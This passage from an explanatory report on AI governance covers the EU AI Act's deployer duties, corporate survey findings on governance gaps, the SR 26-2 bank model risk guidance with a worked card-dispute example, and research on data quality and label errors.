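The three frameworks are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding on organisations that use AI in the EU. Its main duties for deployers apply to uses that it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. Posting invoices is not on the list, and neither is handling home insurance claims. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

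- follow the developer's instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell workers before using it on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

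Public bodies, and some private deployers such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A large company that breaches its duties as a deployer can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The dates have changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties by more than a year in most cases:

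| Date | What starts to apply to deployers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as most emotion recognition at work, and a duty to give staff enough knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose deepfakes and to tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
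| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Commission also proposed replacing the duty to train staff with a duty on governments to encourage training, so employers should check the current wording.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that an organisation complies with the Act, because the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system, while the standard covers the organisation. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos also note that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised European standard, so the EU does not recognise it as a way to show compliance with the law. Other rules cover particular sectors, such as SR 26-2 (the US supervisory guidance on banks' models) and the state laws on companies that develop the most capable AI.

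### What large companies say they do

In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY published a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, summarises the results:

- 98% had a formal AI governance policy.
- 91% were piloting or deploying AI agents, and about half of those had not updated their governance to cover the risks of agents.
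- 47% said their organisation had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deadline.
- 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.
- 36% had experienced an AI incident with material negative effects.
- Among organisations that put AI through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems.

If 98% of respondents had a policy and 47% knew of a case of bypassing it, at least 45% must have had both. The 47% may be too low, since executives don't hear about every shortcut and have little reason to admit to those they know of. But it also combines respondents who knew of one bypass in several years with those who knew of one a week. Geller (2026), in *Companies' AI strategies don't account for their agentic tools*, quotes EY's conclusion: "Formal governance and operational effectiveness are not the same thing."

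The result on assurance reviews is encouraging but easy to overrate. A company that reviews 20 systems will almost certainly find a problem in one of them, and the problem could be a missing signature. According to Neely, the reviews also changed decisions about deployment, which is more informative because it suggests that reviewers had some real power. It does not establish that the changed decisions prevented any harm.

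EY has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells assurance, and *Know Your AI* advertises its services to strengthen companies' accountability for AI. The survey reports that nearly every company has a policy, many ignore it and reviews find problems, all of which helps EY sell reviews. This interest probably influenced which questions EY asked and which results it put first, though it doesn't make the answers false.

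Other firms that publish such surveys have similar interests. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports two surveys from companies that sell AI governance software. In IBM's, 77% of technology executives said that adoption was outpacing governance. In OneTrust's, 96% of respondents said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. One project is a low threshold, but such delays are a plausible reason why people bypass governance. A delay affects the project team immediately, while the harm that a review prevents is uncertain and may affect someone else.

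The 98% figure is also probably unrepresentative of organisations in general, because EY surveyed senior people at very large American companies, which have lawyers and compliance departments to write policies. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* cites an ISACA survey of IT and business professionals in Europe, in which only 31% of organisations had a formal and comprehensive policy. EY did not require the policy to be comprehensive.

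Executives may also not know which controls they need. GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business* describes a 2025 EY survey in which respondents had to match the right controls to five AI risks. Only 12% answered correctly, and only 11% of chief risk officers did. EY decided which answers were correct, but the survey tested knowledge, whereas most of these surveys only ask for opinions. The low score also makes executives' confidence in their own controls less convincing.

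That confidence varies a lot with the question. Earlier in 2025, EY (2025) surveyed 975 executives and concluded that only a third of companies had the protocols to meet every part of EY's own responsible AI framework, though a company could fall short of it and still have sensible controls. In December 2026, EY and Oxford Economics reported on 1,754 business and government leaders. Forty-one per cent let AI agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

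### Claimed and actual readiness for an audit

A company that can pass an independent audit has at least some evidence that its controls operate. To be ready for one, the manufacturer, for instance, needs records as well as a policy document. For any invoice the system posted in March, it should be able to show which model handled it, its confidence score, who had approved the threshold and whether anyone checked the result.

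Many companies seem to overestimate how ready they are for an AI audit. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) puts the share that are actually ready at 27%. There is no single accepted test of readiness for AI. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the standard used, and a strict assessor could make almost any company look overconfident.

The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton found much less confidence when it surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March 2026. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. This is hard to reconcile with the 74% who called themselves ready. The wording may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to say you are ready than to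 be very confident of passing an audit in three months.

Confidence was also much higher at companies that used AI more. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that 7% of respondents at organisations piloting AI were very confident, compared with 74% at those that had fully integrated it. Companies may build better controls as they gain experience, or only those with good controls may get as far as full integration. Executives who describe their AI as fully integrated may also be more optimistic generally. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, because nobody audited the companies.

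Boards may be part of the problem. In the same survey, 75% of boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% had not set expectations for governing AI. Tom Puthiyamadam of Grant Thornton blamed competitive pressure, telling Axios that the "urgency to deploy has outpaced the urgency to create guardrails". His firm sells help with those guardrails, but his explanation fits the bypassed reviews in EY's survey.

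### Formal structures that exist for show

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for the gap between policy and practice. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, investors and the public expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. Following the structures closely might interfere with the work, so organisations keep the two apart and avoid inspecting either too carefully, a practice called decoupling.

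A decoupled AI policy would bring the manufacturer some benefits, since the company could show the policy to customers and auditors while the accounts department carried on as before. The directors may sincerely believe that staff are following the policy.

The EY survey is consistent with decoupling but doesn't establish it, because companies also sometimes break rules that they mostly follow. Telling the two apart would require knowing what happened after each bypass. The policy still had some effect if a senior manager had to approve the exception, record the reason and arrange a review after launch, but it was probably for show if nobody noticed. The same question arises with other compulsory procedures, such as surgical checklists.

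### The governance inversion hypothesis

Decoupled governance has little effect on the work, whereas under *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* more governance can weaken an organisation's control over its AI. Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School, who proposed the hypothesis, describes four mechanisms:

1. **Fragmentation of authority.** Regulation leads an organisation to spread responsibility among legal, risk, security, data and audit staff. At the manufacturer, each might have to approve part of the invoice system, and none could stop it alone.
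2. **Symbolic governance expansion.** The organisation sets up visible bodies with little power, such as an ethics committee that publishes principles but has no say over the confidence threshold.
3. **Externalisation of control.** The organisation answers for the results, but the supplier controls the model. Regulation may deepen this dependence if the organisation buys compliance tools from outside as well.
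4. **Authority paralysis.** Layers of procedure and fear of liability delay action. If the invoice system starts making errors on Monday and staff wait for a committee that meets on Thursday, it may post another 2,400 invoices in the meantime.

Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest where AI is complex, suppliers control much of it and internal authority was already weak. As a remedy, he suggests concentrating the power to veto or pause a system and securing access to technical information, rather than removing regulation.

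Frimpong's argument is conceptual, and he did not test it. Each mechanism is plausible, and the six German officials' accounts of separate compliance units with vetoes give the first some support. But they could be weak, and other mechanisms may work in the opposite direction. For example, a risk department that examines the invoice system might discover that nobody can switch it off, and so increase the company's control.

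The third mechanism seems to depend least on regulation. Most companies use outside models because building their own would cost far too much, and they would use them even if there were no AI law.

A test would also have to separate the effect of governance from the effect of complex, opaque AI. Companies with the most complex and opaque AI probably attract the most regulation and set up the most committees, and they would have the least control over their systems even if every committee helped. To support the hypothesis, researchers would need to follow similar companies over time and find that those that added more governance became slower to stop a faulty system.

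### Joining requirements to daily work

If governance fails because it is separate from the work, one response is to let the people who do the work decide how to govern it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tried this at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. The company makes software for training and work in industrial settings. Its products did not count as high-risk under the AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future products did.

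Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, extracted 14 requirements from the Act, covering matters such as documentation, data, logging and human oversight. In November 2025 eight members of the development team met for 90 minutes. Working in three groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement and suggested what else to do, then charted the suggestions by effort and likely impact. The authors and the chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, and the tasks went into the developers' existing task system.

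Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the team wanted logs to trace errors that customers reported, so it installed one tool for both purposes. Other requirements described what the team already did. An audit found that the existing design made it clear enough to users that they were dealing with AI, so the team only had to document the design.

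The third group of requirements seemed pointless to the developers. They rated the benefit of technical documentation beyond compliance as "negligible", and placed formal risk management in the chart's "Money Pit" corner, for high effort and low impact. The problem was partly legal uncertainty. The Act provides for a simplified documentation form for small companies, but it still wasn't available 18 months after enactment.

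Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos think the difference depends on who benefits. Developers took a requirement seriously if it helped users or themselves, and saw it as box-ticking if it mainly helped auditors and regulators. This finding is useful for designing controls, but it also limits what workshops can do. Outsiders often cannot judge a system without documentation, and a company with something to hide would benefit most from neglecting it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight needs this evidence, and suggest presenting documentation to developers as a way to understand and improve their own system.

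In the study, at least one certified company turned legal text into engineering tasks and carried out some of them, which is a reasonable counterexample to the claim that formal requirements are never put into practice. Two participants wrote that they had once seen regulation as an annoyance or a "necessary evil" but had come to see it as a possible source of product improvements.

This was a single workshop at a very small company, run by the person responsible for its success, although an outside facilitator also took notes. There was no comparison group, and the authors do not know whether the change in attitude will last under ordinary deadlines. They did not measure whether the product became safer. A large deployer such as the manufacturer would also face a different problem, because the accounts staff who use the invoice system cannot rewrite it. Even at the start-up, seven of the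 eight participants agreed after the workshop that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources.

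## How is one AI system assessed, approved and monitored?

American banks have the most developed routine for checking a single AI system. They have used statistical models to score borrowers for decades, and one of their regulators had published guidance on examining those models by 1997.

Suppose a US bank with $80 billion in assets wants a machine-learning model to handle card disputes, in which customers ask for their money back because a payment was fraudulent or the goods never arrived. The model estimates the probability that a claim is valid, and the bank refuses the claim if that probability is too low. The bank receives 50,000 claims a year and refuses 10,000 of them.

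### The guidance on bank models

The main guidance for such a model is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually known by its number, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. The main changes were:

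- The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- They define a model as a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules.
- A bank may class a model as immaterial, and then do little more than list it and watch for changes in its performance and use.
- A bank may start using a model before validation is finished if it has an urgent business need and adds suitable controls.
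- SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 leaves the timing to the bank.

The consulting firm KPMG describes this as a shift away from "validating everything". That could improve safety if expert validators spend less time on trivial models and more on important ones. But the bank decides which models are trivial, and it saves money each time it classifies one that way.

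SR 26-2 is not itself enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

### The inventory entry and the risk rating

The bank first records the dispute model in its inventory, ideally while developers are still building it. The entry lists the model's owner, purpose, version, data sources and known weaknesses. It also helps the bank see risks that several models share. For example, if the dispute model and a fraud model rely on the same file of merchant records, an error in the file could cause both to fail on the same day.

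The bank then rates the model. The regulators separate several ideas that people often merge into a single "high" or "low":

| Term | Meaning in SR 26-2 | The dispute model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Risk from the model's assumptions, complexity, inputs and limited data | Fairly high, since it uses hundreds of variables and has seen few claims against new kinds of merchant |
| Exposure | How much the model's output matters to business decisions | 50,000 claims a year |
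| Purpose | The nature and importance of the model's job | It decides whether customers get their money back |
| Materiality | Exposure and purpose taken together | High |

In SR 26-2, inherent risk is roughly how likely the model is to be wrong, and materiality is how much an error would matter. The overall model risk depends on both. Most risk management uses "inherent risk" more broadly, to mean the whole risk before controls.

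The distinction is useful because a model's materiality can change even if the model stays the same. If the bank used the model only to decide which claims staff should read first, a mistake would delay a customer by a day or so. If a manager later let it refuse claims, its materiality would rise sharply. The regulators therefore want banks to watch for conditions that could make an immaterial model material, and they warn that even an accurate model can be high-risk if people misuse it.

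### Testing, validation and effective challenge

The developers test the model first. They might train it on claims from 2023 and 2024, then check how well it predicts the outcomes of claims from 2025. Predicting later claims is harder than predicting a random selection of old ones, because fraudsters and merchants change their behaviour, but it is closer to what the model will face in use.

The next step is validation, which includes checking conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense for the purpose. Suppose the developers trained the model to predict which claims staff had paid in the past. A validator might point out that the claims staff paid were not necessarily the valid ones. If staff had wrongly refused many claims about cancelled flights, the model would learn to do the same, and it would still score well on the developers' test because the test counted those refusals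 as correct.

Validators also carry out outcomes analysis, comparing the model's output with what happened. This is hard for the dispute model because the bank has no record of the error when a customer accepts a wrong refusal. The validators would have to pick some refused claims at random and investigate them from scratch. Suppose they estimate that the model wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year. That is 2% of all claims, but one in ten of the 10,000 claims the bank refuses.

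All of this depends on what the regulators call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. An analyst who discovers the problem with cancelled flights has the expertise and independence, but lacks the standing if the head of the card business can launch the model anyway because the Christmas season is coming.

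The regulators also say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure, so a bank does not necessarily need a separate validation department. This is reasonable, since a separate department can be incompetent, but it makes poor validation harder for outsiders to spot, because they can check an organisation chart much more easily than how rigorous the validation is. The regulators give no figures on how many faults validation finds, and they acknowledge that substantial risk can remain after it.

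### What the errors cost, and whether a second check is worthwhile

The bank now has to decide whether a 2% error rate is acceptable. It can start by calculating the expected loss, as in the airline chatbot example. If a wrong refusal costs the bank $400 on average in complaint handling, compensation and lost customers, then 1,000 wrong refusals a year give an expected annual loss of $400,000.

Suppose a second check, by different software with staff to resolve disagreements, would cost $3 a claim and catch 60% of the wrong refusals. It would cost $150,000 a year and prevent 600 errors, saving $240,000. The bank would be $90,000 better off, but would still expect to lose $160,000 from the wrong refusals the check missed.

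The check breaks even when the errors it prevents are worth exactly what it costs:

break-even catch rate = cost per claim ÷ (error rate × cost per error) = $3 ÷ (0.02 × $400) = 37.5%

This figure is useful because the bank probably does not know the true catch rate. If the check caught six of ten known errors in a test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, and the check might lose money. If it caught 30 of 50, the range would be about 46% to 72%, all above the break-even point.

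The calculation can also suggest a better control. Since the check is meant to catch wrong refusals, the bank has no need to check the 40,000 claims it pays. Checking only the 10,000 refusals would cost $30,000 and catch the same 600 errors, so the gain would be $210,000 and the break-even catch rate would fall to 7.5%. (The bank may want another check for claims it wrongly pays, which the sum ignores.)

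The calculation leaves out several other things, including false alarms. If each false alarm costs $25 in staff time to resolve, wrongly flagging just over 7% of the 49,000 correct decisions would cancel the full check's $90,000 gain. Staff who deal with thousands of false alarms may also start dismissing real ones.

Rare disasters are harder to include. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a fault makes the model refuse nearly every claim from some group of customers, costing the bank $20 million in repayments, fines and legal fees. That adds $200,000 to the annual expected loss. If the chance is 0.1%, it adds only $20,000. In either case, the bank could run the model for ten years without such a failure, so it could not tell from its own records which figure is right. The expected loss is also the same whether the bank loses $200,000 every year or has a 1% chance each year of losing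 $20 million at once.

Most importantly, the $400 is the cost of an error to the bank, not to the customer. When a customer gives up after a wrong refusal, the bank may lose almost nothing and may even keep money it owes. If the average wrongly refused claim is for $600 and 700 of the 1,000 customers never get their money back, those customers lose $420,000, which is more than the bank loses. A bank that looked only at its own expected loss could reduce that loss by making it harder to complain. It should estimate the harm to customers separately, though some harms, such as a missed rent payment or an eviction, are hard to express in dollars.

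### Risk scores and false precision

A bank with several hundred models cannot analyse each one at this length, so it may use a score to decide which to examine first. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) proposed an elaborate score in *CORTEX*. They argue that organisations cannot tell whether a chatbot that invents facts is more dangerous than a recommendation system that is losing accuracy, because the EU's AI Act sorts uses into broad categories and NIST's framework has no scoring method.

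Muhammad and colleagues used more than 1,200 recorded incidents to sort AI failures into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. To score one, an assessor multiplies its likelihood by its impact, using a curve that gives extra weight to severe outcomes. The assessor then adjusts the result for the setting, the applicable governance rules, the system's technical weaknesses, its deployment conditions and the risk that remains after controls. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation with varied inputs to show how much the score could change and how bad the worst cases are.

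The last stage improves on a single number, and Muhammad and colleagues are right that a fixed score can make a changeable system look stable. But the simulation can only vary the assumptions it is given. Incident records are also a poor basis for estimating likelihood, because they leave out the systems that worked and so cannot show what share of systems fail.

Simple scores can also rate very different risks the same. Suppose the bank rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Everyday wrong refusals might get 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, while the $20 million disaster gets 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so both score 5. Yet their expected losses could differ by a factor of 20. They also need different controls, since a monthly sample may reveal the wrong refusals but will probably be too slow for the disaster. The curve in CORTEX would give the two risks different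 scores, but the size of the difference would depend on the curve's shape.

A score of 7.3 also looks more precise than "high", even if it would drop to 6.1 if one assessor changed their mind. The $400,000 estimate may be just as wrong, but the bank can compare it with what it pays out next year. It can test the scores only by checking whether systems with higher scores caused more harm. I would use scores only to set the order of work, and base the decision on the underlying estimates and their ranges.

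### Approval and monitoring

Validation normally ends with a report on what the model can and cannot do, and the approval should reflect those findings. The bank might approve the dispute model for claims under $2,000, exclude cancelled flights until the developers retrain it, and require the second check on every refusal. If the bank launches before validation is complete, the regulators suggest telling the people affected about the model's limitations and then restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The bank would still need to validate a model bought from a supplier, though it might have to do so without seeing the code.

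Once the model is running, the bank needs to know whether it still works, because customers, products and markets change. For example, a model trained on ordinary purchases may do badly when the bank introduces payment by instalments.

Suppose staff investigate a random 100 of the model's refusals each month, before the second check has corrected any. At the usual error rate, they should find about ten wrong refusals, but chance alone will produce seven in some months and 13 in others. The bank therefore needs a threshold for opening an inquiry. If the threshold is 16 wrong refusals, a false alarm will occur in about one month in 25, and if the error rate doubles, there will be about an 87% chance each month of triggering an inquiry. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but waste more staff time on false alarms.

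A sample like this detects a general decline well but can easily miss a severe fault that affects few people. If the model starts refusing every claim from customers of one small online shop, the monthly sample of 100 may not include any of them. The bank could also track refusals by type of merchant and customer, and read complaints as they arrive.

### The gap for generative AI and agents

Suppose the bank now wants to replace the model with an AI agent that reads customers' emails, asks merchants for evidence and issues refunds. SR 26-2 does not cover the agent, because regulators excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They said only that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls. The bank therefore has much less federal guidance for the agent than for the model, even though the agent is less predictable and can send money. According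 to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers have to sort out for themselves many concerns about AI, especially about agents.

In April the regulators promised to ask "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). That request does not seem to have appeared by early December. But in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that the guide includes generative AI.

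On 4 November the OCC followed with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name comes from an executive order and refers to the technologies the government previously called artificial intelligence, not to superhuman systems. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This sensibly corrects SR 26-2, which excludes both kinds of system.

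Under the framework, the bank might record what the agent may and may not do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises these points and stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. For refunds of $30, a human on the loop may be enough if that person can stop the agent in time.

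Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators had been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the OCC publishing its framework three weeks later.

### Stopping a faulty system

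If the April sample for the original dispute model contained 23 wrong refusals instead of about ten, the model's owner would need the authority to stop it and enough staff to take over its work, as the head of claims at the insurer does. The bank receives about 137 claims a day, seven days a week. If each takes 20 minutes by hand, staff would need about 320 hours a week, or eight full-time employees, to handle them. Without those employees, customers would have to wait if she stopped the model. A partial stop may be better, with the model still approving claims and staff deciding all the ones it would refuse.

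Many organisations seem unsure how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and related fields. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could do it, 32% thought they could do it within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (ISACA, 2026) reports that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. *The AI Security Gap* (ISACA) reports that only 12% had one that their organisation tested regularly.

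The 56% does not mean that most organisations would be slow, because a privacy lawyer may not know how to stop a system that an engineer could switch off in a minute. The answer also depends on which system the respondent had in mind. ISACA sells training and qualifications in AI audit and security, so it benefits from alarming results. But an organisation might well call these people during an incident, and their uncertainty would delay the response. The 32% is not very reassuring either, because few organisations regularly test such estimates.

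The dispute model handles about six claims an hour, averaged over day and night, so taking an extra hour to switch it off would do little harm. A fault that nobody noticed for a month could affect about 4,000 claims. The bank would therefore gain much more from detecting faults sooner than from switching the model off faster. The reverse may be true for an agent that makes thousands of payments an hour.

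### Finding the cause

The bank should save a copy of the faulty version and its data before anyone repairs the model, since a hasty fix can destroy the evidence. For each decision, it also needs the records an auditor would ask for and the exact information the model received. A separate log should show when anyone changed the model or its data sources.

The investigators can then run the same claims through the system again, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the March version of the model makes the same mistakes on April's claims, which suggests that the later update did not cause them. When the investigators restore the old format of the merchant records, the mistakes disappear. They find that a supplier had begun to leave the delivery date blank for some orders, and the model treated a blank as proof of delivery.

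That explains the wrong refusals but not why they reached customers. Perhaps nobody had set up an alert for blank fields, or the second check used the same records and made the same mistake. The bank would need to fix these weaknesses too, find and repay the customers it had wrongly refused, and validate the repaired system before restarting it. A generative model is harder to investigate because the same input may produce different answers. Investigators may have to repeat each test many times and compare how often the error occurs.

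In ISACA's survey, 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators, while 27% had little or no confidence. Confidence is a weak measure of ability, but an organisation that has not kept the records an investigation needs cannot create them after the incident.

### Retirement

The bank may eventually retire the dispute model because a better one is available or because repairing it costs more than it saves. Switching it off can cause failures elsewhere. If the fraud department's own system uses the model's estimates, it may stop working or, worse, keep using the last estimates it received. The inventory should show such connections, which is one reason to keep it up to date.

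The bank should remove the model's access to customer data but keep its decision records, and preferably a working copy of the model, for as long as customers can challenge a refusal. The successor needs its own validation and approval, even if it does the same job. If both models assess the same claims for a period while only the old one makes decisions, staff can investigate the cases where the models disagree before the new one affects any customer.

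## How do data quality and data access affect AI failures?

The fault in the bank's dispute model came from blank delivery dates in a supplier's data. Whether data is good enough depends on its use. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) cites Wang and Strong's 1996 definition of data quality as how far the data meets the user's needs. For example, a list of addresses may be fine for sending Christmas cards but useless for pricing flood insurance.

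### Five ways for a loan table to fail

Researchers often test loan-scoring methods on a table of 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Each row describes a borrower and records whether they kept to the contract. The popular version of the table turned out to have severe errors, which UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) corrects as far as possible. The table illustrates five dimensions of data quality:

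| Dimension | Meaning | How the loan table fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Values match the facts | The popular version labels some single men as women |
| Completeness | Nothing necessary is missing | No field is blank, but the real loan amounts are gone and only altered figures remain |
| Consistency | The same thing always has the same code or name | The two versions in circulation give the same code different meanings |
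| Timeliness | The data is recent enough for its use | The loans are 50 years old, and one field records whether the borrower had a landline |
| Representativeness | The data resembles the cases the model will face | 30% of the loans are bad, far more than the bank really had |

Inaccurate data labels can make a fairness check wrong. RDocumentation's *GermanCredit*, a reference page for the popular version of the German credit dataset, describes one group of borrowers as divorced, separated or married women. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the same code also covers single men. An analyst who used the old labels to check whether a model treated women fairly would have counted those men as women. The corrected version doesn't fix this, because nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the codes.

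The compilers deliberately included a high share of bad loans because a model learns little from a handful of defaults, but a model trained on the table will overstate the risk of default unless the user adjusts for this. Suppose 5% of a bank's loans go bad. The odds of a bad loan are then 5 to 95, compared with 300 to 700 in the table, so the table overstates the odds about eightfold. If the model gives an applicant a 50% chance of defaulting, the real odds are about 1 to 8 and the real chance is about 11%. A bank could make this correction only if it knew how the compilers had chosen the loans, and the popular version of the table came with no background information.

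The table also includes only people who received a loan, so it gives a model trained on it no direct information about applicants the bank rejected, some of whom would have repaid.

### Training data, retrieved documents and live inputs

Data can cause failures when a model is trained, when a system retrieves documents, and when it receives live inputs. A lender might train a scoring model on past loans, as above. It might also give its loan officers an assistant that searches the lender's policy documents and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Both systems also act on live inputs, such as the income on a new application.

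The repair depends on which data is wrong. An error in the training data affects the model until someone retrains it, and may be almost impossible to detect from outside. Correcting an outdated policy document can fix the assistant's next answer. A wrong live input may affect a single applicant, but a broken data feed can affect everyone, as the blank delivery dates did.

### Data cascades

The best-known study of how data problems develop in practice is from 2020, before language models were widely used. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people building AI for purposes such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

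The researchers, who worked at Google, were looking for "data cascades", in which an early data problem causes further harm later on. They found that 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one and 45.3% two or more. They identified four triggers:

- **The physical world (54.7% of interviewees).** Developers trained models on clean data and then used them in messy conditions. Some models for detecting eye disease failed when there were specks of dust on the images.
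- **Too little knowledge of the subject (43.4%).** A team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers disputed the locations. Most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data.
- **Conflicting rewards (32.1%).** Nurses, farmers and patrollers often had to collect data on top of their normal jobs, with little or no extra pay. In one health project, 25–30% of the recordings were too short to use.
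- **Poor documentation (20.8%).** A robotics team lost four months of medical data, partly because collaborators had changed its structure without understanding the context.

Cascades from the first trigger could take two or three years to appear, and almost always appeared after launch. One interviewee who worked on credit and insurance estimated that 10–15% of the past claims decisions in his training data were wrong. A model trained on those decisions would repeat the mistakes.

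The 92% is the share of interviewees who described a cascade, not the share of projects that failed. The harm ranged from wasted time to injuries among the people the projects were meant to help. Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and relied on interviewees' own accounts, so the study is much better evidence of how data problems spread than of how often they occur.

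### Damaging data on purpose

Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) measured the effect more directly, by experiment, in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*. They took nine datasets, including the corrected German loans, and damaged one aspect of quality at a time, for instance by removing values or swapping labels. They usually increased the damage in steps of ten percentage points. They then ran 15 common algorithms, five for each of three types of task. For the two types that involve training, they damaged the training data, the test data or both.

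Missing values, wrong values and wrong labels did the most harm in tasks like separating good loans from bad. Inconsistent names and exact duplicates did little harm, although duplicates hurt two of the algorithms on the small German loan table. An organisation with a limited budget should therefore probably look for wrong and missing values before paying anyone to remove duplicates.

Most of the models lost no more than 10% of their F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, even when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong. Missing values did the most harm when they appeared only after training. A lender that trains its model on complete data and then gives it half-empty application forms may do worse than one whose training data had some gaps. This is consistent with the example of dust on the eye images.

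These results probably make real data errors look less harmful than they are, because Budach and colleagues damaged the data at random. If a lender mislabels a random tenth of its loans, many of the mistakes will cancel out, but if the mislabelled loans are mostly to recent immigrants, the model will learn something false about immigrants. The experiments also used fairly simple algorithms on tabular data, so the exact percentages do not apply to language models.

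### Errors in the tests themselves

Wrong labels in test data are a separate problem, because they mislead the people who decide whether to use a model. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and five paid online workers checked each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

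Workers checked the labels that an algorithm had flagged in ten datasets and found that about half were wrong. The average error rate across the datasets was at least 3.3%, and it may be higher because the workers didn't check unflagged labels. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. ImageNet, a well-known image collection, had 2,916 errors among 50,000 test images, or about 6%.

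In the two test sets that Northcutt and colleagues studied in detail, correcting the labels did not change which models scored highest. But larger models tended to reproduce the labelling mistakes, which raised their scores on the uncorrected tests. On ImageNet, a smaller model would have outperformed a larger one on the corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images had been 6% higher. Company data is often noisier than well-known test sets, so the researchers advise companies to correct at least their test labels before choosing a model. Correcting test labels is much cheaper than correcting all the training data.

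### Flawed documents and poisoned training text

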